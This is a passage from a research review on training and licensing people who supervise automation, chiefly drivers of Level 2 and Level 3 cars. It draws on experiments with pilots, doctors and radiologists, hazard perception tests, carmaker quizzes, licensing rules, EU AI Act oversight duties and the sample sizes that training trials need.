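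A later experiment with 45 people was a stricter test because it included both kinds of training and tested people a week afterward. One group trained for three and a half hours with a fully reliable system, one with a system that misdiagnosed faults, and one with a system that missed them. In the test, everyone encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses caused many more errors than missed faults did. Training had produced differences in trust between the groups, but these disappeared during the test.

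So practising with one kind of failure might even make another kind more dangerous. Someone who has learned that a system sometimes fails to give a warning may conclude that any warning it does give must be correct. An experiment with a simulated combine harvester fits this explanation. Sixty younger and 60 older adults had to spot obstacles with the help of an imperfect alarm. When most of the alarm's errors were missed obstacles, people relied on it too little while it was silent and too much when it sounded. When most were false alarms, they did the reverse.

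Both patterns are roughly sensible responses to the alarm people faced. They become a problem when a course contains only one type of failure and the real machine has several. Drivers might brake for every false warning if they practise only with silent failures, or ignore a real warning if they practise only with false ones.

Some types of failure are also harder to handle than others. In another process-control experiment, people got used to an aid that worked perfectly, and then it either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Accuracy fell modestly when the aid disappeared and much further when it was wrong. In a car, the closest equivalents are automation that switches itself off with a chime and automation that keeps driving towards a stopped vehicle. Courses in which people mainly practise responding to takeover requests are therefore probably preparing them for the easier case.

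*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects beginners and experts alike. Manzey also worked on the experiments in which failures during training made people check more. The review's conclusion is compatible with those results if "prevent" means "eliminate". Exposure to failures seems to reduce errors of the kind that people have practised, at least for a while, but leaves many others. An employer or a car company should still want that reduction if it takes only a few minutes of video.

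The participants in the Berlin experiments were all engineering students with hours of training. They also knew exactly what correct behaviour looked like because every fault had a definite set of readings to check, whereas a driver has no such list.

### Events that nobody announces

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, and in much the same way each time. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested how well this prepares them for real emergencies. They gave 18 airline pilots stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded well and consistently when an event came as it would in a training session, but more slowly, less appropriately and in more varied ways when the same event came unexpectedly.

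These professional pilots had rehearsed the correct actions for years, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. In a scheduled exercise, pilots know from the timetable which emergency they are facing, but in flight they have to work it out. Drivers who could list potholes among the limits of their car but failed to spot them had a similar problem.

An experiment at Delft University of Technology tested a remedy. Twenty airline pilots practised flying a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, which was unfamiliar to most of them. When one engine fails in such an aircraft, the other pushes it to one side, and below about 80 knots the pilot can no longer hold it straight at full power. Each pilot made 14 practice runs with an engine or rudder failure, which took about half an hour in total.

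Ten pilots practised in the usual way, doing all the runs of one type before moving on to the next. They knew what would fail and repeated nearly identical situations. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the types of failure and varied the timing, the wind and the side on which the failure occurred. Before each new pair of runs, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and they learned what it was after the first run.

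Both groups then flew a circuit in which an engine gradually lost power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nobody had practised this combination or learned how to land with it. The table shows their results.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway (of 10) | 9 | 2 |
| Lost control in flight (of 10) | 0 | 4 |
| Average throttle on the working engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
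| Average time to name the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |

Rearranging the same half-hour of practice produced a very large benefit, which is unlikely to be due to chance despite the small groups. Assignment wasn't fully random, because the researchers moved two instructors and a pilot with more experience of light aircraft into the predictable group to balance the groups. If anything, that should have helped the predictable group. The throttle settings suggest that the other group did better because its pilots understood that more power would make the aircraft harder to hold straight.

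Varied practice didn't clearly help pilots notice that something was wrong. They named the engine failure no sooner, and although they were faster on average to name the rudder failure, only 12 of the 20 named it at all. Every practice run had contained a failure, so they had never needed to decide whether there was one. The training helped them understand and handle a problem once they knew about it, which is closer to a Level 3 takeover than to Level 2 monitoring.

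The benefit also had limits similar to those in the Berlin experiments. Learning how asymmetric thrust works did not make the pilots better at dealing with surprises in general. Before the main test, they flew a circuit in which the airspeed indicator slowly drifted away from the true speed. The two groups took an average of 118 and 136 seconds to identify this fault, and the difference wasn't significant.

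In a report for the FAA, the Dutch research organisation TNO (2022) compared two forms of simulator training for stalls, called "freeze" and "dynamic", and found a weaker effect. In a surprise test, pilots in the dynamic group tended to be better at recognising both stalls and situations that were not stalls. Supervisors need this kind of improvement because it doesn't come from suspecting a stall everywhere. But the differences were only trends, and TNO found few other effects.

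Designers of online courses can vary the scenarios with almost no extra effort by shuffling the clips, removing headings such as "Sensor failures", and changing the weather and traffic each time. The Delft experiment combined several of these changes, so its results don't show which one matters most. They also suggest that designers shouldn't judge a course by how well people do during practice, because pilots with varied practice generally took longer to identify the failures while training, even though theirs was the better course.

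### Teaching people where an AI model errs

People who check an AI model's advice have an advantage over drivers, because their trainers can examine thousands of the model's past answers, find where it tends to be wrong, and choose examples that show this pattern. *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) presents a method for choosing these examples. The method assumes that people judge a new case by recalling the most similar example they have seen and trusting or distrusting the AI accordingly. It then picks a small set of examples that would lead such a person to the right decision as often as possible.

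They tested the method on online workers who answered questions with an AI's help. During the lesson, workers tried each example, saw whether the AI was right, and drew their own conclusions about when to rely on it. Those who drew the right conclusions later performed better than those who didn't. This is encouraging, but the difference may partly reflect ability, because workers who can infer a pattern from a few examples may also be better at answering questions.

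In a 2023 follow-up, Mozannar and other colleagues found groups of cases in which people misjudged the AI, had a language model describe each group in plain language, and taught users the descriptions before they started work. The tasks were spotting traffic lights in road images and answering questions. The method could make people and AI more accurate together, although the benefit was clearer for the images than for the questions. Needless overrides lower accuracy, as missed errors do, so people can't raise it merely by trusting the AI less.

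Literacy lessons teach how machine learning works in general instead of how one model fails. Chiang and Yin (2022) gave members of the public a short lesson on a common weakness of models, which may do much worse on cases unlike those they learned from. The lesson reduced over-reliance on the model. Such lessons are useful when nobody has mapped a particular model's errors, but users still have to recognise unusual cases.

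Example-based teaching also depends on the system continuing to make the same errors. If a company updates its model, examples from the old version may teach users to distrust answers that are now correct. Car manufacturers have the same problem with software updates.

### AI-trained doctors and faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) shows how much error people can miss after AI training. In this trial, doctors diagnosed written cases and could consult a language model if they wished. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists 44 participants, who had to be registered in Pakistan and to have completed structured training in using ChatGPT or a similar model. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the training covered what language models can do, how to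 write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

Each doctor had six cases. Half of the doctors received sound advice on all six, while the other half received advice into which the researchers had inserted errors on three. Patel, writing in the medical newsletter *AI-Rx*, reports average diagnostic accuracy of 84.9% for the group given only sound advice and 73.3% for the group given some faulty advice. He gives the difference as 14 percentage points, probably after statistical adjustment, since the raw averages differ by 11.6. If the whole loss came from the three cases with faulty advice, the doctors scored about 23 points lower on those.

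Because all the doctors in the trial had received training, the results can't establish Patel's conclusion that automation bias is not an education problem. Untrained doctors might have lost 23 points on the faulty cases, or 50. The results show only that a substantial problem remained after this training.

They also don't show whether the training helped doctors tell sound advice from faulty advice. To find out, researchers would have to give both kinds of advice to trained and untrained doctors. The made-up scores below show two ways training could appear to work.

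| | Accuracy with sound advice | Accuracy with faulty advice |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained doctors | 85% | 55% |
| Training that improves discrimination | 85% | 70% |
| Training that only lowers reliance | 72% | 70% |

Both courses would look equally good in a trial that used only faulty advice. But the course that lowers reliance would remove most of the AI's benefit, so doctors would do about as well without the AI.

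Other recent trials leave the same gap. One randomised 72 physicians to test a behavioural nudge against automation bias while they used ChatGPT-5.1, but all of them had AI training, so it too had no untrained group. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a case exercise with a chatbot. Even a clear improvement wouldn't show whether the lecture or the practice was responsible. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from a language model when they also receive AI-literacy training. That is a good reason to offer the training, but doctors could get better results by using sound advice more effectively, without catching more errors.

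In these trials, skill at the underlying task seems to protect people from a system's mistakes more than anything else does, though not completely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced radiologists' from 80% to 20%.

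When the AI's suggestions were correct, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at ordinary results might have thought experience no longer mattered. A short course can't supply experience, and experienced radiologists may differ from beginners in other ways. Still, the result supports practising the task without the AI as part of learning to supervise it. It also illustrates a hazard of ordinary software demonstrations, which, like this experiment, tend to begin with a run of perfect answers.

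### A scenario set for the Level 2 driver

The following example applies these findings to an online course of 40 short clips for drivers of Level 2 cars. "Tested" means researchers have trained drivers on this type of situation and measured their behaviour afterwards. "Inferred" means the support comes from another task or from a related driving decision. "Untested" means none of the experiments described here shows whether practising the situation helps.

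| Scenario | What the clip shows | Right response | Clips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the operational design domain | Roadworks cover the lane markings while the car is still steering itself | Take over before the markings end | 6 | Tested |
| Silent failure | The vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car, and the automated car doesn't slow down | Brake | 6 | Inferred |
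| False alarm | A collision warning sounds on an empty road under a bridge | Check the road, carry on, and take the next warning seriously | 4 | Untested |
| Correct automation | The car slows smoothly behind a queue | Keep watching and leave it alone | 12 | Inferred |
| Return from distraction | The view moves from the navigation screen back to the road, with a hazard in half of the clips | Work out what is ahead, then brake or carry on | 8 | Untested |
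| Two failures in a row | The steering lets go in a bend, and then the car doesn't slow for traffic beyond it | Steer, look ahead again, and brake | 4 | Inferred |

Half of the 40 clips call for the driver to act, so a driver who always intervened would score 50%, with a d' of 0. By contrast, a driver in the Southampton course could score 85% by always answering that the automation was unsafe. The equal split is based on judgement rather than on an experimental finding, and it makes failures far more common than they are on the road.

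Only one row in the table counts as tested, and its results are mixed. Drivers in the Southampton simulator learned to leave the automation off in glare but mostly failed to react to potholes. The training clips should therefore include limits of the automation that are hard to see, and sometimes pause for trainees to say what condition the road was in.

The reason to include silent failures in training is that Bahner and colleagues found a benefit from practising with missed faults. These are also the failures people most need help with. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays and overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. They did worse when the workload was high. The task differs from driving, though, because a driver has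 to pick out one stopped car from a whole scene rather than check a set of screens.

The scenario set should include false alarms because the harvester experiment suggests that people who practise only with silent failures will rely too much on warnings. That experiment measured how people adapt to a faulty alarm while using it, not whether a few false alarms in a course make drivers respond better to warnings later. The false alarms could easily make drivers respond worse, so a trial should test these scenarios before anyone uses them widely.

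The training includes clips of automation working correctly so that drivers don't learn to distrust it all the time. Drivers who took the Southampton course still switched the automation on when it was safe, but that decision is only related to the decision to leave it alone while it works. The clips should include manoeuvres that look alarming, such as firm but adequate braking, because drivers don't need to practise leaving the automation alone on an empty road.

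Returning from distraction is the scenario closest to the San Antonio crash, but the evidence for training it is poor. In the most relevant study, Sahaï and colleagues found that practice made drivers faster at Level 3 takeovers but didn't improve where they looked. A clip can make drivers identify what is on the road before choosing an action, but it can't teach them to stop looking at the navigation screen, because they don't choose when to look up during the course.

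Jipp's experiment shows that when two failures happen in a row, people react more slowly to the second. The Delft pilots show that varied practice can help with a combination of failures they have not rehearsed. Neither finding was tested in a car. A video can show whether drivers look ahead again after dealing with the steering, but the steering itself needs a simulator or a test track.

The course should shuffle all 40 clips and give no hint of which type comes next. After each clip, feedback should explain what the driver could have seen and when. Drivers who got a clip wrong would then see a second version with different traffic, to test whether they had learned the principle or just remembered the answer.

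Short clips keep people alert, so they imitate a long drive poorly. The course could therefore end with half an hour of uneventful motorway driving in which the car fails once, without warning, to slow for a stopped vehicle. Many drivers would probably miss the failure. Those who do may learn the most from the exercise, as the warned students in Berlin seem to have learned from their first missed fault.

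## Licence tests, quizzes and operator rules already in use

Great Britain has required learner drivers to pass a test based on road scenarios since 2002, and the main study of its effects links it to fewer crashes among new drivers. People who supervise automation do not have to pass a comparable test, although carmakers set short quizzes and licensing authorities are adding driver assistance to what learners study. Laws on professional supervisors require qualifications and training but give little detail on how to check that someone can catch a failure.

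### Britain's hazard perception test

Learners take the hazard perception test on a computer as part of the theory test. Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025), in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, explain that candidates watch clips from a driver's point of view and press a button when they spot a "developing hazard". A developing hazard is one that will force the driver to slow down or steer, such as a vehicle emerging from a side road. The test has 15 of these, each worth up to five points, and earlier presses score more. The Independent reported before the launch that the pass mark would start at 38 out of 75 and rise to 44.

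Candidates don't lose points for pressing when no hazard is developing, although they score nothing for a clip if they press continuously or in a pattern. Someone who presses whenever they are slightly suspicious can therefore do well, so the score partly reflects how readily a person responds. That matters little for driving by hand, where easing off for a pedestrian who stays on the pavement does almost no harm. A test for supervisors would also have to count needless interventions.

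Wells and colleagues followed new drivers for up to three years to find out whether the hazard perception test reduced crashes. *Cohort study of learner and novice drivers II*, by Wells and Baughan, describes a plan to contact 8,000 people every three months between November 2001 and May 2005 as they took the practical test. Those who passed would get questionnaires 6, 12, 24 and 36 months later. The hazard perception test began in November 2002, so the study included drivers who had taken it and drivers who hadn't.

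The usual summary of the results is that the hazard perception test reduced accidents on public roads by 11.3%. An awards director gives that figure in *Hazard perception test wins road safety awards*, a 2014 news story from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the test. REF, the British assessment of university research, applies the reduction more narrowly, to "certain types" of accident. If 1,000 new drivers would otherwise have had 150 accidents of those types, the test would have prevented about 17.

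The study could not rule out other causes. It did not randomly assign learners to take or skip the hazard perception test, and the drivers who took it had mostly learned later, when cars, traffic and teaching may have been different. Some people in the later groups hadn't taken it either, because a pass in the theory test stays valid for two years. But they had waited unusually long before passing the practical test and may have differed from other learners in ways that affect safety. The accident figures also relied on drivers' answers to questionnaires. Some drivers never reply, and only eight of the 16 groups received all four questionnaires, according to the dataset record, *Cohort II*.

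If the reduction is real, it probably comes from training rather than selection. About 85% of attempts succeed, and people who fail can soon try again, so the test keeps few of them off the road for long. But it gives almost everyone a reason to practise, and Wells and colleagues found that 96% of candidates had used preparation materials. Researchers at TRL, the transport research company where Helman and colleagues work, had already found that training brought learners' scores close to those of experienced drivers. Practising for this test is useful because the test resembles the job, unlike the number puzzles someone might practise to pass a working memory test.

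Some evidence also suggests that the scores identify riskier drivers. Helman and colleagues know of only two official hazard perception tests that independent researchers have checked against collisions, those in Britain and New South Wales. Boufous, Ivers and colleagues (2011), in *Attempts at the Practical On-Road Driving Test and the Hazard Perception Test*, studied the New South Wales test by linking 20,822 young drivers' test attempts to their crashes.

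Queensland, another Australian state, uses a hazard perception test to decide when to lift restrictions on new drivers. Those who fail spend another year barred from driving in the dark or with friends in the car. According to *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, their crash risk in that year is still 25% higher than that of drivers who passed. The gap might be larger without the restrictions.

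A 25% higher crash risk among people who fail the test would be a poor reason to refuse them a licence, because most of them would not crash. If 8% of those who passed crashed within a year, 10% of those who failed would. The higher risk may still justify a year of restrictions.

The British test has also changed since Wells and colleagues studied it. In 2015 the DVSA began replacing the filmed clips with computer-generated ones, but nobody checked whether the new clips measured the same skill until Helman and colleagues did a decade later. They showed 16 clips to 105 drivers who had held a licence for at least ten years and to 73 people who were learning or about to start. The experienced drivers averaged 55.6 out of 100 and the learners 48.3. Two clips didn't show the expected pattern, which is a good reason to test each clip before using it.

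This comparison doesn't show that the new clips predict crashes. The experienced drivers were also 19 years older on average. Learners now practise so much for the test that comparing them with experienced drivers may become less informative. Helman and colleagues cite a study in which experienced motorcyclists responded later than novices unless they had taken advanced training, perhaps because the novices had recently prepared for the test.

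An authority could use this format to test supervisors, but the clips would have to show what the automation is doing. Candidates currently look for anything a driver must respond to, whereas a supervisor also has to judge whether the car is already responding. A good score on short clips is also weak evidence that someone would still be watching after an hour on the motorway.

### Quizzes inside the car

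UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems in European cars, which it calls driver control assistance systems. According to Jalopnik's *European Tesla Owners Now Have Full Self-Driving*, it requires manufacturers to educate drivers about how such a system performs, to avoid "misinterpretation, overestimation, or difficulty". Manufacturers can meet this requirement by informing drivers, without testing their driving.

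Tesla has added a quiz to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a Level 2 system despite its name. In April 2026, the Netherlands became the first European country to allow the system. Before using it for the first time, a driver must complete an on-screen tutorial about the controls and answer two questions: which picture shows the system switched on, and whether the driver is responsible for safe operation while it is on.

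The first question has some value, because people sometimes think automation is on when it isn't. The second is hard to get wrong, especially for someone who wants the feature. Neither covers a situation the system can't handle. The San Antonio driver would probably have passed the quiz. Its main effect may be to give Tesla a record that the driver accepted responsibility.

XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, also makes drivers pass a test before it unlocks its automated features. The tutorial and test take about ten minutes (Ingram, 2026, *China's XPeng enforces special driving test for users of autonomous cars*). XPeng plans to launch its navigation-guided assistance in Europe in 2027 (TechNode, 2026, *XPENG targets 2027 European launch for advanced driver-assistance system*), so European drivers may eventually take a similar test. Ten minutes would be enough to show drivers about ten clips like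 those in the Southampton online course and ask whether the automation would cope, so a short test can measure some judgement as well as knowledge.

Drivers must finish the tutorial before they can use the feature, whereas they can ignore a manual. However, the car may check only whether the tutorial was completed on its account, not whether the current driver completed it. Someone who borrows the car may never have seen the tutorial unless the car can recognise its driver.

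### Changes to what learners study

Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority has added driver assistance to the driver handbook, theory and practical training, and lectures, according to Khaleej Times' *Dubai updates driving licence training to cover advanced car safety systems* (2026). Learners will study systems including collision warnings, blind spot monitoring, lane support, anti-lock brakes, night vision and adaptive cruise control.

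Many of these systems need no supervision in the sense used here. Anti-lock brakes work without any decision from the driver, and a blind spot monitor only gives information. Drivers do have to supervise adaptive cruise control and lane support, which control part of the driving and can fail while the driver relies on them. A course that gives each system equal time may leave little time for the ones drivers have to supervise.

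The EU is making a similar change through its new driving licence directive, which the European Parliament approved in October 2025. Driving tests will have to cover driver assistance systems, along with blind spots, phone distraction and opening doors safely. Member states have three years to write the directive into national law and a fourth to prepare, so many learners will not take the new test until about 2029.

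Both reforms mainly reach new drivers, but most people who buy expensive cars with Level 2 systems have held a licence for years. Under the directive, a car licence can last 15 years, and renewing it involves a medical examination or a self-assessment of health, not another theory test. A quiz in the car reaches these drivers, though it is a weaker test than a licensing exam could be.

### What Dutch assessors would look for

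The Dutch licensing body, CBR, has added guidelines on driver assistance to its practical driving exam criteria for the first time, according to *Introducing ADAS Evaluation into a Driving Exam* (Kharkwal, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Kharkwal observed mock exams and interviewed examiners to develop a scoring sheet. The most important things to assess were whether candidates monitored the systems, took over smoothly and avoided distraction. But the systems worked only in some situations, so examiners couldn't count on seeing every skill in every exam.

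Even an imperfect exam item could affect safety, because Dutch instructors teach what the exam covers. Learners might practise taking over from cruise control just because an examiner could ask them to.

Exams for Level 3 cars raise a further problem because the driver is allowed to stop watching. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) studied what an examiner should look for in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* An automated lane keeping system is a Level 3 system that steers and controls speed on certain roads, often in traffic jams. Eight CBR assessors, whose job includes training new examiners, took the driver's role and did not assess any candidates.

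Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel, a screen showing the road ahead and two smaller screens for the mirrors. A professional driver behind a partition drove the car as the automated system would. The assessors described their thoughts aloud as they travelled through real Dutch traffic jams. When a tablet turned orange or red and made a sound, they had to take over by pressing two buttons. The sessions averaged 73 minutes and together included 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over. The assessors also took over 43 times without being asked.

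The researchers used a large language model to find themes in the transcripts, and a team member checked the quotations against the recordings. They proposed four things for an examiner to assess. The last column of the table gives a difficulty with each.

| What to assess | What a good candidate does | Why it is hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Looking around | Checks the mirrors, blind spots and road ahead as soon as the request comes | A full check could delay urgent braking |
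| Finding the cause | Looks for the reason the car asked for help | The cause may be a fault that nobody can see |
| Stepping in unprompted | Takes over when the car is holding up traffic or making it hard for others to merge | A candidate who simply distrusts the car does the same |
| Knowing who is driving | Confirms that control has changed hands, and uses the buttons correctly | A silent glance at the display is easy to miss |

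The first item might have helped the French drivers who swerved into an occupied lane. But braking would have been enough, and an examiner who insisted on a full mirror check before any action would be teaching candidates to delay braking. It would make more sense for examiners to require the check only before steering and let candidates brake at once.

The way the researchers ran the study may partly explain the second item. The assessors often wondered why they were being asked to take over from the car, and one assessor could only guess that traffic lights were the reason. But the experimenters could issue requests at random, so sometimes there was no reason. Real systems may also issue puzzling requests, though perhaps less often.

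The study shows what experienced assessors pay attention to but doesn't measure how well they take over. Their steering wheel copied the movements of the real one but couldn't steer the car, so nobody could observe whether they braked too hard or drifted out of the lane. Thinking aloud for more than an hour probably kept them more alert than usual.

The assessors hardly ever stopped supervising, although the researchers had told them that they didn't need to watch the road. One put this down to professional habit, and another admitted that ordinary drivers probably wouldn't check their mirrors as often. Bazilinskyy and colleagues treat the assessors' constant supervision as the standard a candidate should meet. They argue that people should prove they can supervise actively before being allowed to use a system that lets them look away, just as pilots learn to fly by hand before using advanced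 autopilots.

The staged approach would keep examiners from marking people down for doing what a Level 3 car allows, if the exam tests supervision separately from everyday Level 3 use. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that drivers who rarely need to supervise may still get worse at it after the exam, and may need periodic refresher training.

The length of the Dutch driving exam is a bigger obstacle. It lasts about 30 minutes, so it has room for only a few short periods of automated driving and can't test whether someone stays attentive on a long, dull drive. The researchers suggest covering this in training instead, but no trial described so far has shown that training keeps drivers attentive on such drives.

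An exam for Level 2 cars may be more urgent. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that several manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems because of cost, weak demand and the narrow range of conditions in which they work. Level 2 cars are much more common, and their drivers, unlike Level 3 drivers, have to watch the road all the time.

### Rules for professional supervisors

Germany has some of the most specific entry requirements. Since 2021 it has allowed driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" oversees them. The supervisor, who can work from a control room, can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or switch the vehicle off, but does not steer it. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have a technical or engineering qualification, training on the vehicle and a driving licence.

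An engineering background may help someone understand why a vehicle has stopped and whether it is safe to continue, but it is less clear that it helps them notice when a vehicle has misjudged a junction. Griffiths and colleagues' results in air traffic control suggest testing people on the judgement the machine has to make, in this case whether a manoeuvre is safe in traffic. An engineering degree doesn't show whether someone can do that, and requiring one excludes experienced bus drivers and dispatchers who might do the job well.

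Germany regulates remote driving separately. Since December 2025, a five-year trial scheme has allowed people to drive cars on public roads from a distant workstation. The rules cover the drivers' licence, fitness and training. Remote drivers steer the cars themselves, so evidence about how safely they drive would not show how well technical supervisors catch a machine's mistakes.

German law requires applicants for a bus licence to pass a test of concentration, attention, reaction speed, orientation and ability to cope with stress, and to pass it again when they renew from the age of 50. Anyone who needs a bus licence to supervise an automated bus would presumably face the same test. But lawmakers designed it for people who drive by hand, and Calvert and colleagues doubt that the best bus drivers would make the best supervisors.

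Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes two kinds of self-driving vehicle. The first has a "user-in-charge" on board, who must be licensed and fit to drive and must take over when the vehicle signals. This person is generally not liable for how the vehicle drives itself. The second kind does not need anyone on board who can take over, and a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the journey.

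The Act leaves much of the detail about operators to later regulations, so ministers could still require operators to test their staff on realistic failures. The government aims to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027. The Act requires the vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it sets no standard for how often a remote supervisor should spot a problem.

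The EU AI Act covers a much wider range of work, including some uses of AI in hiring, credit decisions and border control. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or override its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

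These duties don't yet apply. A 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how organisations use them, such as software that ranks job applicants. They will apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as some medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Most rules for cars come from separate vehicle legislation, so Article 26 will have little effect on drivers of Level 2 cars.

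Article 4 of the Act sets a broader duty, which has applied since February 2025. As originally adopted, it requires organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy", whether or not the system is high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a weaker duty, under which governments and the Commission would only have to encourage AI literacy. Article 26 matters more for supervisors because it concerns the specific people who oversee a particular system.

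Article 26 doesn't define competence or set a way to measure it. A hospital could give its radiologists a lecture on automation bias, or it could show them 200 scans with AI markings already known to be right or wrong and measure how well they tell which are which. Both could count as preparation for oversight, but only the second would test whether a radiologist can catch the AI's mistakes. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed structured AI training and still made many more errors when the advice was faulty.

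An employer who wants to choose overseers by aptitude test should also check whether AI scores the applicants. If it does, the test may itself be a high-risk system, and someone competent would then have to oversee it.

The table compares the rules. "Capacity" means a general mental ability such as attention, and "none found" means we found no published results on safety.

| Rule | Knowledge, skill or capacity? | Renewal | Published outcome data |
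|---|---|---|---|
| British hazard perception test | Skill at spotting hazards on video | None once licensed | About 11% fewer accidents of certain types, from a study that wasn't randomised |
| UN Regulation 171 | None tested; manufacturers must inform drivers | No test to renew | None found |
| Tesla's tutorial | Knowledge (two questions) | Taken once | None found |
| XPeng's test | Probably knowledge | Not announced | None found |
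| Dubai's curriculum | Knowledge, with some practical training | None announced | None found |
| EU driving licence directive | Knowledge of driver assistance | No repeat theory test | Too early |
| Dutch practical exam | Skill, where the car and route allow | None once licensed | None found |
| German technical supervisors | Technical qualification and training on the vehicle | Must keep a valid driving licence | None found |
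| German remote drivers | Licence, fitness and training | Must keep a valid driving licence | Too early |
| British Automated Vehicles Act | Driving licence and fitness for users-in-charge; operators' staff depend on regulations | Depends on regulations | Too early |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | "Competence", with no set test | No fixed interval | Too early |

Retesting matters more for automation than for driving by hand, because a software update can fix one weakness in a car and introduce another overnight, whereas a child stepping out from behind a parked van is the same hazard as in 2002. A licensing authority would struggle to retest millions of drivers after each update, but a carmaker could do it easily by showing drivers a few clips of what has changed before the system will switch on again.

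## How to measure whether supervisor training improves safety

Almost none of the rules for supervisors have published evidence that they prevent crashes, partly because crashes are so rare that a trial that counts them needs tens of thousands of drivers. A simulator trial needs only a few hundred, but drivers who avoid a simulated collision the day after a course may not avoid a real one six months later.

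### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5% of drivers crash in a year, and that training would cut this by a tenth, to 4.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of untrained and trained drivers who crash. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. In this case n is about 28,000. Because the formula squares the difference between the groups, halving that difference roughly quadruples n.

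The table applies the formula to four outcomes. All the percentages are assumptions.

| Outcome | Untrained | Trained | People per group | What a clear result would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision after one simulated failure | 59% | 40% | 105 | Training changes what drivers do in that simulator |
| At least one near miss in six months, from vehicle logs | 30% | 27% | 3,600 | Training changes everyday driving |
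| Any crash in a year | 5% | 4.5% | 28,000 | Training prevents crashes |
| Crash with the automation on, in a year | 0.5% | 0.45% | 297,000 | Training prevents crashes during supervision |

Detecting a 10% relative reduction in simulated collisions, from 59% to 53%, would take about 1,100 people per group, far more than in any driver training trial described so far. The simulator trial is small partly because its sample size is based on a much larger expected effect.

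The last row matters because a course on supervising automation should mainly prevent crashes that happen while the automation is on. If those make up a tenth of all crashes, preventing a tenth of them would cut the overall crash rate only from 5% to 4.95%. Detecting that change would take nearly 3 million people per group, or about 297,000 if the trial had records of whether the automation was on during each crash. A university couldn't run even the smaller trial, but a manufacturer that can put a tutorial in every new car conceivably could.

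These figures also assume that everyone takes the course. If half of the drivers skip it, the average effect halves and the 28,000 rises to about 116,000. Researchers should still compare everyone offered the course with everyone who wasn't, and measure uptake separately. Comparing only the drivers who finished the course with the untrained group could exaggerate its benefit, because people who finish courses are probably more careful to begin with. The on-road experiment in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* measured how much drivers engaged with the training materials available to them.

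### A training trial that counted crashes

The closest precedent is a trial with new drivers in California, reported in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training* (Thomas, Rilea and colleagues, 2016). The researchers recruited 5,251 people aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test. In alternate weeks, each licensing office gave them either the full computer training, known as RAPT, or only its opening test. RAPT shows trainees nine situations in photographs taken from the driver's seat, such as a hedge that hides part of a crosswalk, and they click where they would look. It teaches people to drive by hand, but its format is close to that of a scenario course for supervisors.

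The training seemed very successful in tests of how well people look for hazards. Trainees spotted an average of 2.0 of the nine hazards before the training and 6.8 afterwards. Thomas and colleagues also describe earlier research in which trained drivers on real roads looked at hazards correctly 64% of the time, compared with 37% for untrained drivers. But in the year after getting their licences, the trained drivers in California averaged 0.082 crashes and the others 0.089, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The training had no detectable effect on traffic violations either, although it didn't cover traffic law.

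RAPT may still reduce crashes, since the results are consistent with anything from about a quarter fewer crashes to about a tenth more. With roughly 2,600 drivers in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a reduction of about a quarter or more. Detecting a reduction of a tenth would have taken around six times as many drivers.

Trained men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained men, while trained women had 10.7% more than untrained women, not a significant increase. Thomas and colleagues call this perhaps the first encouraging evidence that brief computer training can make new drivers safer, at least if they are men. Another trial should confirm the result before anyone relies on it. The researchers hadn't expected men and women to respond differently to the training, and the evidence that they did was only just significant (p = 0.047) in the model they chose from five.

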